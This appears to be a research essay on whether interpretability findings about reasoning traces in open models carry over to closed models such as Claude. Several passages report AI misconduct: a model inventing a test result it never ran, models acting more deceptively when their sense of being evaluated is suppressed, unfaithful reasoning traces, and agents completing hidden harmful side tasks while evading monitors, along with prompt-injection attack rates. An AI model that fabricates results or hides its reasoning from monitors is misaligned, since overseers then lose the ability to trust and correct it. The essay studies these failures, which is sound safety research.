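When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic explained that the reasoning traces sounded more detached than the answers because it hadn't applied its usual character training to the reasoning. Its later system cards describe training only in outline. The Mythos 5.1 card lists public web pages, other datasets and text from other models as pretraining data, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". That outline doesn't specify a reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of steps or who wrote any example traces. Mowshowitz's review of the next card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful differences in the description of training.

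According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. It was at least the second such incident. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to a group of partners because of its capabilities.

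Such exposure could teach a model to hide its "bad thoughts", a risk that OpenAI found in its own research. It makes the model's wording harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the scores depended on the trace or that the model learned to hide anything. R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" can't be the result of a scorer that rewarded the word, but that kind of explanation can't be fully ruled out for Mythos Preview's wording.

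In the card for Mythos 5, the next model in the line, Anthropic also reported that the model's reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret. But Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 for both illegible and unfaithful thinking, though slightly worse than Opus 5, in an automated audit where other models carried out about 4,100 investigations of each model.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

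Anthropic's best-known study of Claude's internals, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), predates most of this work and examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model without long reasoning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a substitute network that expresses the model's computation in recognisable features. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt, producing an attribution graph. To check a graph, they suppressed or boosted features in the real model and looked at whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

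One experiment tested whether Haiku's written working matched its internal computation. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, which it can't do reliably without a calculator. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that Haiku had derived the 0.8 from the user's answer, since 0.8 times five is 4. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched Haiku's written working.

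A written step can be a real calculation in one case and a rationalization in another, and the two look the same to a reader. The causal evidence for this is good, but it covers only a few lines of working. The team also found the method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trace of several thousand tokens would be much harder to graph, and Haiku did not routinely backtrack through traces of that length.

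Anthropic later released code for drawing such graphs of open models. Researchers can therefore test the method, but not the results for Haiku.

### Reading and suppressing internal states

For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and produces a description of it in words. The procedure went like this:

1. Monitoring flagged transcripts of concerning behaviour, mostly from an early snapshot of the model.
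2. An investigator built on Claude read each transcript along with the descriptions, and looked for places where they differed from what the model had written.
3. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no way to run code, and the descriptions at the quoted tokens indicated that it had never run the simulation and was making up the result. In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months advising a user who had come to depend on it. The descriptions repeatedly called the conversation a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

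In the pattern closest to the open-model findings, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, though the descriptions suggest that it had already decided. This resembles what Boppana and colleagues found in gpt-oss and R1, where probes could read the answer early in the reasoning. They scored their probes against known answers on hundreds of questions, whereas Anthropic gives no rate for its pattern and started from transcripts that were already suspicious, so nobody can tell how common it is.

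The descriptions are also model-generated, and may be plausible but wrong. In the fabrication case, the description has outside support because the model couldn't run code, but there is no such check on when it "decided" something. Anthropic didn't change the activations in this analysis to see whether the behaviour changed, so by the three-grade standard it is a measurement, not an intervention. The activations came from the early snapshot, not the released model.

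According to All Things How, a technology site that summarised the system card, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more deceptively when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, and the increase was larger than in earlier models. Like the steering experiments on R1 distills, this experiment altered a model's internal representations and observed the effect on its behaviour. The result suggests that some of Opus 4.7's good conduct in tests depended on a representation of being tested. However, that representation has no obvious connection to backtracking, and we can't judge the experiment's controls from a second-hand summary.

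Outsiders can't repeat any of this on Claude. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a review of the alignment chapter by Mythos 5, another Claude model, which had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and found that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. The review is a useful check against misreporting, but it doesn't replicate the results because Mythos 5 was reading Anthropic's own records.

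### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark from the user or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

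Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made a model mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

These results show that a trace often leaves out a cause of the answer. The experiment didn't test whether the trace itself affects the answer. A trace can still pass along a cause it leaves out, as in *Thought Branches*, where the Qwen distill's traces made the hinted answer more likely even after the researchers had removed the hint.

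Anthropic had tested the effect of written reasoning on the answer more directly in 2023, on a chat model that predated reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the model relied on its reasoning varied widely by task.

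For recent models, Anthropic's published comparisons are mostly between thinking on and thinking off. In one set of tests, an attacker planted instructions in the material that Claude read while operating a computer. Against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, 5 of 2,800 attempts (0.18%) succeeded with thinking on, and 100 of 2,800 (3.57%) succeeded with it off. The successes came from only one of the 14 scenarios with thinking on and four with it off, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but thinking also lowered the rate for Sonnet 5, from 4.86% to 2.25%.

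Anthropic discloses that it initially ran the "without thinking" tests of its Claude 5 models with thinking turned on. It corrected the figures, but outsiders would have struggled to find the error from the results alone.

Mythos 5.1 seems to depend much less on its trace in SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete an ordinary job and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With the prompt that worked best, Mythos 5.1 succeeded almost equally often with thinking off, at low effort and at maximum effort. This evidence is limited, because the model wrote very little reasoning even at maximum effort, so the three settings barely differed.

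LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines, is more informative. With thinking off and a limit of one short sentence per turn, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts, so it doesn't need a long trace for that. It also escaped detection more often with thinking off (about 22%) than with thinking on (about 13%), but the monitor could read the trace, so thinking gave the monitor more evidence to detect.

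A model's actions may not follow from the reasoning trace it writes. In one test, Mythos Preview was given work to continue in which it seemed to have already taken small steps to compromise research. A later checkpoint continued compromising the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, its output was also much more likely to be unfaithful to its written reasoning.

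Claude models are also getting better at controlling what they write in the trace. Anthropic gave them hard questions along with simple instructions for the trace, such as avoiding a certain word. Mythos 5.1 followed these instructions more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the trace has become harder to monitor.

### Backtracking, key sentences and weight changes in Claude

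None of these studies repeats any of the three findings from open models.

Anthropic describes Claude's thinking as a process that checks intermediate results and "abandons paths that do not hold up". As part of its work on model welfare, it also tracks repeated answer reversions during training, and it found fewer in Mythos 5.1 than in other recent models. Both sources describe behaviour similar to backtracking, but neither identifies a counterpart to the backtracking direction, meaning a direction in the activations that predicts or causes a change of course. The Opus 4.7 experiment suggests that Anthropic could look for one with tools it already has. Anthropic could also run the natural language autoencoder on the tokens just before Claude backtracks. This might help show what the signal represents, which Ward and colleagues couldn't determine for the Llama distill.

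The evidence from Claude is too coarse to test the finding about key sentences. Switching thinking off shows what the whole reasoning trace contributes, and the hint experiments show what the trace omits. Neither tests the effect of a single sentence. Only someone able to restart the raw traces could test that in a current Claude model.

These documents contain not even a partial counterpart to the findings on weight changes. They don't include a count of the weights that stayed unchanged, though Anthropic could produce one in an afternoon from the snapshots it saves at various points in training.

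## How training, size and hidden traces limit inference to closed models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the three findings on a closed reasoning model. Anyone who attributes these mechanisms to the o-series or Claude is relying on an argument for transfer, which goes roughly like this:

1. The mechanism recurs in several open model families.
2. Closed reasoning models come from the same kind of training.
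3. Closed reasoning models therefore probably have the mechanism too.

Inferring from open models to closed ones is sensible when direct tests are impossible. But it works only if the open families are reasonably separate from one another, the training is similar, and size makes little difference.

### Nine models, or two?

If nine separately built models all show an effect, a tenth probably will too. If the nine are close relatives, the effect may just be a family trait. The nine reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues compared with their bases make a good worked example:

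| Base family | SFT on R1's traces | ORZ reinforcement learning | QwQ's SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 14B, 32B | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | 32B |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | None | None |

The total depends on what counts as separate:

- There are nine reasoning models.
- They started from seven base checkpoints, because ORZ-32B, QwQ-32B and the largest distill all came from Qwen2.5-32B.
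- They cover four combinations of base family and training.
- No more than two of them differ from each other in both base family and training. One has to be the Llama distill, and the other can be QwQ or any ORZ model.

The eight Qwen2.5 models provide much less evidence than eight separate cases would about whether a result holds across base models. A count of two is still too harsh for some purposes, such as comparing training methods, where a shared base helps by ruling out the base model as the cause of any difference.

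The three models that Cheng and colleagues steered come from three developers, but every pair is linked through training. OLMo 3 and the distill were both trained on R1's traces. OLMo 3 and Qwen3-32B were both trained on text that QwQ-32B generated. Qwen3-32B and the distill both descend partly from Qwen2.5 models, which Qwen used to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining.

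Some open models are also trained on text from closed ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that the SFT data for OLMo 3 Instruct includes text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This makes it more likely that open and closed models write alike, but it is much weaker evidence that they share internal mechanisms. Similarly, an R1 distill's fluent use of "wait" doesn't show that it has R1's mechanisms.

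gpt-oss may be the most separate of the open families, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed who wrote any example traces for it. It is also the family in which researchers have tested the three findings least.

### One base model, trained in different ways

Most closed reasoning models were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, while much of the evidence comes from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To find out how much this difference matters, several teams have each trained one base model in different ways and compared the internals of the resulting models.

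Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one mathematics dataset twice, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. They then used crosscoders to compare each trained model with its base, and measured how far each feature belonged to the trained model:

share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

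Here d is the feature's direction in each model and ‖d‖ is its length. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the trained model has it.

Most features had shares near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many features with shares above 0.8, and reinforcement learning produced very few. A check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same pattern.

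Their intervention is less convincing. They selected 50 features that were stronger in the trained 4B model on questions that only it got right. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected its answers to 21 to 38% of those questions, depending on the test. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model already had the necessary knowledge. But the base model had answered all of these questions wrong, so its score could only go up, and guessing at random among four options would correct about a quarter of them.

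*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) made a similar comparison of attention heads, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT brought many new heads into use, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought fewer into use, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. In a small Llama model, SFT also added heads steadily, but in the early and middle layers instead of the middle and late ones.

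Park and colleagues found the heads by contrasting openings typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the base model's usual openings, so some of the heads may affect style more than reasoning. Disabling a few of them in the 1.5B distill of R1 lowered its 2024 AIME score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The same kind of intervention raised the 7B distill's score from 40.0% to 53.3%, so the effect didn't carry over even to a larger model from the same series.

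*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified 297 attention heads, about 52% of the total, that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer science questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the set of heads the model used included 52% of the original 297, and after further reinforcement learning it included 68%.

Chance alone would produce much of this overlap. A random set of heads would include about 46% of the original heads if it were as large as the SFT model's set, and about 51% if it were as large as the reinforcement learning model's. The two methods still differ, but the SFT model's overlap is barely above chance. The reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so the two methods weren't applied separately to the same base model.

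Other behaviours show the same broad contrast between SFT and RLVR. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code. SFT shifted the models' scores on measures such as refusal, truthfulness and power-seeking by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.5 for RLVR. SFT also weakened the internal separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, while RLVR preserved it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on the same dataset with distillation and with RLVR, and found that the RLVR version relied less on spurious correlations.

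### SFT and reinforcement learning are broad labels

On-policy distillation also changed the features little. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5B distill of R1 with three teachers. None of the three runs created new features, and for at least 98% of the frequently used features, activation frequency changed by less than 20%. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were all trained with this method, so it is now common among large open models.

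A feature for "Wait" showed one of the larger changes, becoming active 35% less often with a teacher called JustRL. It was also active 34% less often in JustRL itself, which is the same distill after reinforcement learning. But in R1-Zero, reinforcement learning made "wait" and similar words several times more common. The effect of reinforcement learning on backtracking seems to depend on the starting point, since a base model rarely writes "wait" and an R1 distill writes it very often.

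SFT doesn't always add features either. Yu and colleagues gave a student SFT on text from the teacher that would later score it, and no new features appeared. Shi and colleagues used solutions written by a separate, stronger model. Perhaps SFT changes a model more when the text is less like what the model itself writes. If a closed developer uses traces from its own earlier models, its SFT might have a milder effect than R1's traces had on Llama.

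Small differences in training data can also have large effects. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes of the models' activations could distinguish the two, but the models often labelled human texts as AI-written and AI texts as human-written. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news text to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. The probes' results for the texts themselves changed little. Two developers could therefore train models in much the same way and end up with ones that represent the same thing but use it differently.

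Reinforcement learning can also change a model's behaviour without obviously changing what the model represents. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe for that information showed no clear trend.

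These comparisons suggest that R1 distills are poor stand-ins for a closed model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but they don't show what very long reinforcement learning does. Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300. The model was still improving when they stopped because they had run out of computing power.

### What closed recipes may add

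Closed developers may also train their models in ways that research on the three findings has barely examined:

| Possible addition | Nearest open example | Comparison with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Function calls in OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT data | None; the same SFT data also leaves out reasoning traces |
| Long agent tasks | None in the models used for these tests | None |
| Preference rewards | DPO in OLMo 3; mixed rewards in R1 and Qwen3-32B | Counts of changed weights only |
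| Pressure on the trace | R1's reward for keeping to one language | None |

Preference training is the easiest of these to study because OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from before and after DPO, though the results may not be simple. *AntiPaSTO* found that the last round of reinforcement learning made OLMo 3 Think easier to steer towards honesty but OLMo 3 Instruct harder, with Instruct's score falling from 0.6 to 0.3. Both models had already gone through SFT and DPO, so the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the rest of the training.

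Training pressure on the trace complicates inference the most. A model discouraged from writing "wait" may still recheck its work, either using different words or without writing anything. A count of "wait" would then fall even if the mechanism stayed the same. OpenAI says it avoids direct pressure on the trace, and Anthropic has applied some by accident, but outsiders can't measure the effect in either case.

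### From 32 billion parameters to hundreds of billions

The findings differ in how far up the size range researchers have tested them:

| Test | Largest model | Known trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering backtracking with a vector | About 32B | None established |
| Confidence and backtracking in unsteered traces | R1-0528, 671B | None established |
| Resampling sentences in mathematics | 14B | None established |
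| Resampling sentences in the blackmail scenario | R1-0528, 671B | None established |
| Receiver heads | 14B | None established |
| Share of weights unchanged by reinforcement learning | R1-Zero, 671B | Often higher in larger models, but their training differs |

Total parameter count can mislead when comparing models. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does a similar amount of computation per token to a much smaller 32B model. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed the sizes of their closed reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell how large a size difference they must extrapolate across when applying findings from open models.

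The best hint of a trend comes from the hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built by steering base models. Averaged over the three sets of problems, the hybrid recovered this much of the gap between base and reasoning model:

| Size | Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | R1 distill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81% | −2% |
| 32B | 68% | 20% |

The difference between the two kinds of training shrinks from about 83 points to 48 at the larger size. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the reasoning methods in R1's traces. If so, the training method might matter less in a very large model. But two sizes are far too few to support a forecast, and the two 1.5B models started from different bases, since the distill came from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics.

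Simple properties may also be easier to read in larger models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the OLMo 3 base models. With a million labelled examples, the error was 0.111 in the 7B model and 0.072 in the 32B model. This is mildly encouraging for finding a confidence direction in larger models, though a direction that is easy to read may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

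### What each measurement needs

Some of these tests require full access to the weights. Others need much less access, but still more than the public interfaces to o-series and Claude models provide.

| Measurement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers with thinking on and off | A setting that turns thinking off, and the final answers |
| Counting backtracks | The raw trace |
| Finding receiver heads | The raw trace and the attention weights |
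| Resampling a sentence | The raw trace, the right to continue from an edited version of it, and many rollouts |
| Building a steering vector | Activations on many traces, with the backtracks labelled |
| Testing a steering vector | The ability to change activations while the model writes |
| Counting changed weights | The weights from just before and just after a stage of training |
| Retraining with some weights frozen | The earlier checkpoint, the training data and the training setup |

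A summary of a reasoning trace can replace very little of the full trace. Suppose a model reaches 19, rechecks it six times without changing it, and the summary reads "confirmed the result". If the summary is accurate, a reader learns that the model checked its answer, but not how many times. This supports a claim about the model's behaviour. Summaries can also show which methods the model considered or whether it reported changing its answer.

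A reader who sees only the summary can't tell that the trace contained six checks, where they came, or whether the first one mattered. Pasting the summary into a new prompt and asking the model to continue would test the effect of the summary, not the trace. Running an open model on the same text would produce only the open model's activations.

### Could similar problems force similar solutions?

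The strongest argument against these doubts is that models may develop similar mechanisms without being derived from a common model. Nearly all are transformers trained on much the same web text, and every reasoning model has to learn when to continue, recheck or stop. If one way of doing this is much easier to learn than the others, models from separate developers will learn it independently.

Some evidence for this comes from outside the study of reasoning. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They mapped the internal states that accompany two failures: getting stuck in repetition and agreeing too readily with the user. They then ran matched examples through the models and looked for directions that varied together across them.

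The maps partly matched across families, and they matched better when Wang and colleagues measured each unit's contribution to a layer's output rather than its activity. So a mechanism's effect may be more similar across models than its pattern of activity. However, a method that searches for the best match will usually find some resemblance. Neither failure is specific to reasoning models.

This fits the results on backtracking fairly well. Adding confidence reduces rechecking in three models, but the best layer ranges from 23 to 47. Without steering, the confidence signal also fails to predict when the distill stops. Convergence could therefore support a general claim, such as that closed models probably have some internal estimate of how well a solution is going, and that it affects whether they recheck. It gives much less support to claims about a particular direction, layer or set of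 heads. It also can't be used to predict which individual weights will change, since that depends on the pretrained weights' values, as Zhu and colleagues found.

The reply also makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Models without a shared teacher should develop similar mechanisms. The RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3 are a fairly good test, although their base model saw some traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.
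- Giving one base model SFT on traces from two unrelated teachers should produce much the same link between confidence and backtracking. If the link comes from imitation, it should vary with the teacher.
- Larger and more capable models should resemble one another more than small ones do.

The smaller ORZ models are evidence against the strongest version of the reply. Like R1-Zero, they were trained by reinforcement learning alone, but Venhoff and colleagues found no feature for checking in them. Evidently such training doesn't always make rechecking prominent in a model's reasoning, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

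### Tests that would settle more

Much of this work could start with OLMo 3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered the 7B and 32B models at the base, SFT, DPO and final Think stages to change how they respond to signs of being tested. Researchers could steer the same checkpoints with a backtracking or confidence vector. They could also train copies of one checkpoint with and without tool use, preference rewards or a penalty on the word "wait", then repeat the measurements on each copy.

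The developer of a closed model could run the original steering experiment on it. The developer would need to build the vector from tokens before the backtracking, compare it with random vectors of the same length, and remove the direction to see whether ordinary backtracking becomes less frequent. It would help if the developer announced the layer, steering strengths and measure in advance, since outsiders couldn't repeat the search.

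An outside evaluator could test key sentences without seeing the weights or the trace. The evaluator would supply the problems, and the developer's system would cut each hidden trace at chosen points, generate the rollouts and return only the final answers. The evaluator could then calculate each step's advantage from those answers.

The full thought-anchor experiment took almost 300,000 rollouts. Testing every tenth sentence first would take about 29,000, and an evaluator could then test more sentences wherever the answers shifted. METR and Redwood Research staff have already read raw traces from OpenAI's agents, but reading a trace doesn't show what the model would have done without one of its sentences.

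Counting changed weights would be the easiest test. A developer could publish the share of weights in each layer that are bit-identical before and after reinforcement learning, along with the number format, learning rate and number of steps. These figures would not reveal the weights.
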